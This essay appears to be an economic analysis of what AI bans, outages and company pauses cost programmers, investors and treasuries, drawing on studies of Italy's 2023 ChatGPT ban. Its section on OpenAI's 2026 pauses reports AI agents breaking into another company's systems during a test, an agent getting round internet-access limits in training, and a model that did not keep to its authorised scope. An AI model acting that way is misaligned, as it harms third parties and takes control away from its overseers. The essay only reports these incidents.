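Three papers use data from GitHub, a website where developers store and share code, to measure what happened to Italian programmers. Each compares the change in Italy with the change in other European countries over the same days.

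Kreitmeir and Raschky (2023) studied about 8,200 users in Italy, Austria and France in *The Unintended Consequences of Censoring Digital Technology*. Among those who listed an employer or other organisation, the chance of publishing a finished version of some software fell by about half in the first two working days of the ban, then recovered. Only about 2.4% of these users published one on a typical day, so the fall was 1.2 percentage points. Broader measures of their activity didn't change significantly.

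A year later, Kreitmeir and Raschky replaced this paper with *The Heterogeneous Productivity Effects of Generative AI* (2024), which covered more than 36,000 users and added Spain to the comparison. They found no significant effect on overall output in the first four working days, but users closed about a third fewer "issues" (reported bugs or requested changes). Less experienced users were about 10% more likely to produce something in the first two days, and project owners accepted more of their work. Kreitmeir and Raschky suggest that ChatGPT had been giving beginners code with errors they couldn't recognise, and cite a test in which 52% of its answers to programming questions were wrong.

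Bonabi, Bana and colleagues (2025), in *Beyond Code*, reached nearly the opposite conclusion about beginners. They followed 88,022 users in Italy, France and Portugal from eight weeks before the ban to four weeks after. Losing ChatGPT reduced coding activity by 6.4%, with the largest effect on beginners, and reduced developers' use of new programming languages by 8.4%.

The longer period is an advantage because a programmer can spend four days finishing work that ChatGPT has already helped with. But it also leaves more time for something else to slow Italian programmers that April, which would look like an effect of losing ChatGPT because only Italy had the ban. The papers report a modest overall effect but differ on who was affected.

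A 6.4% loss of output over four weeks costs the treasury very little. If a programmer on a fixed salary produces €60,000 worth of work a year, the employer loses about €295 of it. With corporate tax at 24%, the government loses €71, and it still collects the full tax on the salary.

### Ways around the ban

Italians also found ways to keep using ChatGPT. A virtual private network (VPN) makes a user appear to be in another country. On the first working day of the ban, Google searches for VPNs rose 52 points on an index from 0 to 100, according to the earlier Kreitmeir and Raschky paper. Use of hidden entry points to Tor, a network that conceals a user's location, rose about 9% that week.

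Many employers don't allow these tools on office computers, so a ban probably restricts large companies more than freelancers. Programmers could also legally use GitHub Copilot, a coding assistant that runs on OpenAI's technology, and the rival chatbot Claude. The studies therefore measure the effect of losing one AI product, rather than all AI, on people who could replace it or get around the ban.

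These workarounds could also reduce the revenue of a government that taxes AI use. A customer who appears to be in France may pay French tax on the subscription, so Italy could lose that revenue while Italians kept using the service.

### What investors made of it

Italy's ChatGPT ban affected share prices more than it affected programmers. Bertomeu, Lin and colleagues estimated in *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI* (2023) that shares in Italian companies where ChatGPT could help with more of the work did about 9% worse during the ban than those of similar European companies. Smaller and newer firms suffered most. The Italian market as a whole didn't change significantly.

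A fall of 9% is hard to explain by one month without a chatbot. If a company earns the same profit every year and investors discount at 5%, a month's profit is about 0.4% of its value, so even a company that earned nothing in April 2023 should have lost only that much. Prices didn't recover in the two months after ChatGPT returned, so Bertomeu and colleagues suggest that investors may have expected tougher rules to follow. It is also possible that something else was hurting these companies.

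The version published two years later, *The impact of generative AI on information processing* (2025), focuses on financial analysts, and its abstract omits the share-price result. Analysts in Italy issued fewer forecasts than foreign analysts covering the same companies, and their forecasts became less accurate. *Capital Market Consequences of Generative AI*, asset manager Mirova's summary of the working paper, reports a 29% fall in the number of forecasts.

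If the 9% estimate is roughly right, a government that taxes investment gains could lose more from investors' fears about future bans than from the ban itself. California would be especially exposed, because its budget relies heavily on those taxes.

### Outages

AI services also fail without government involvement. *AIDA* (2026) records 5,868 incidents at 30 providers, of which 709 affected software developers and lasted between one and 24 hours. Outages are useful to researchers because they occur at roughly random times, so a change in people's work during one is unlikely to have another cause.

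*Does generative AI facilitate investor Trading?* (Cheng, Lin and Zhao, 2025) used ChatGPT outages to test whether investors rely on the service. Share trading fell significantly during outages, especially in companies that had just published news, according to the abstract in Marginal Revolution's *Trading with ChatGPT* (2025). In a country that taxes share purchases, an outage would therefore reduce revenue for a few hours, but much of the tax may only be delayed because investors can buy the next day. *Generative AI and Asset Management* (Sheng, Sun and colleagues, 2025) also used outages to check its estimate that hedge funds that adopted AI earned 3 to 5 percentage points more a year. Most of that gain belongs to the funds and their investors, and the treasury receives only a share.

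Customer support seems to suffer less when AI goes offline. *AIDA* cites research by Brynjolfsson and colleagues, who found that support agents who had worked with an AI assistant for several months kept their faster pace when it went down. This suggests that the agents had learned from the assistant. In a longer stop, existing staff would keep some of this benefit, but new employees would never acquire it.

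People who lose AI for several days notice how much they depend on it. *Oops! ChatGPT is Temporarily Unavailable!* (2026) followed knowledge workers through four days without language models and found gaps in how they did their work. It also cites a 2024 Microsoft survey in which three-quarters of knowledge workers already used AI at work. ChatGPT was four months old when Italy banned it. The same ban today would interrupt far more work, so the 2023 estimates are probably too low now.

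An outage is a poor model for a long planned withdrawal. Companies don't hire staff or change suppliers because a service is down for an afternoon. Over a year, they would adapt, which would lower the cost, but they would also run out of work they could put off, which would raise it.

### When the company itself decides to wait

In 2026 OpenAI paused some of its own work without being ordered to. During a test in July, its AI agents, which can carry out long tasks on their own, had broken into the systems of another AI company, Hugging Face. Axios reported in August that OpenAI had paused part of the training of its latest models for two weeks. OpenAI kept its largest planned training run on hold until 28 August, according to its *Path to Astra* (2026), and began releasing its new model, GPT-6 Astra, on 3 September.

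A second pause followed within weeks. On 20 September an agent got round limits on its internet access during training. OpenAI then said it would pause other training and testing of its most capable models, according to the Press Trust of India's *OpenAI pauses training of top AI models after agent bypasses internet curbs* (2026). At the end of September, Reuters, citing the Wall Street Journal, reported that OpenAI had shelved the public release of GPT-6.1 Astra, planned for October. In internal tests the model had not reliably kept to what it was authorised to do.

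OpenAI could still sell the models it had already released. Press reports put its annual recurring revenue at over $40 billion in mid-August and close to $70 billion in late September. The later figure comes from unnamed sources, and the two may not measure the same thing. Still, neither is evidence that the August pause interrupted sales.

A training pause can bring in money if the company has customers waiting. Suppose a two-week pause frees 100,000 chips. At the August rent of nearly $3 an hour for an H100, the company could earn about $100 million by using them to serve customers. It is worse off later, when its next model is late.

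Delaying a new model costs a company much less than taking its existing models offline. Suppose a company earns $70 billion a year, and a new model would have added 10%. A three-month delay would cost it $1.75 billion, while taking all its models offline for three months would cost $17.5 billion, ten times as much. The delay would cost more if some customers left for a rival with a better model.

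Governments can ask a company to limit a model's release, which is milder than taking the model offline. According to DW, OpenAI was also asked to limit its GPT-5.6 model to vetted partners at first, and the wider release followed in July. Since customers did not yet rely on the model, nobody had to reroute software or ask for a refund. A finance ministry should therefore prefer a review before release to a recall afterwards, provided the review finds the problem.

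### From one model to all of them

The cost of losing Fable 5 can't simply be scaled up to estimate the cost of losing the whole industry. Suppose AI saves a company $100,000 a month, and the second-best model would save it $95,000. Withdrawing the best model costs the company $5,000 a month, while withdrawing every model costs it twenty times as much, even if the best model had only a small share of the market. The better the substitutes, the less useful the cost of one withdrawal is for estimating the cost of withdrawing every model.

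A shutdown is also easier to carry out quickly when it involves only one company. Anthropic ran Fable 5 on computers that it or its cloud partners controlled, and it obeyed the order despite disagreeing with it. A general withdrawal would have to reach every provider, including foreign ones, as well as companies that run freely published models on their own machines. No supplier can switch those models off remotely. The Italian searches for VPNs suggest that many individuals would look for a way around the order within a day.

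Neither government had to maintain its stop for long, either, because each wanted a specific fix that the company could deliver in weeks. Both ended the stop once they had the fix. The Italian and American orders were more like suspending a licence than closing an industry. If a government stopped AI because nobody yet knew how to make it safe, no company could end the halt by adding a filter or an age check.

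Neither government depended on revenue from the service it stopped, so these cases don't show whether losing revenue would deter a government. The political complaints in Italy were about competitiveness, with deputy prime minister Matteo Salvini warning that the country would fall behind the rest of Europe. The Dutch state did stand to lose revenue from the Groningen gas field, and it delayed the closure for years. A government that drew a third of its budget from AI might not let an official shut down a service at short notice.
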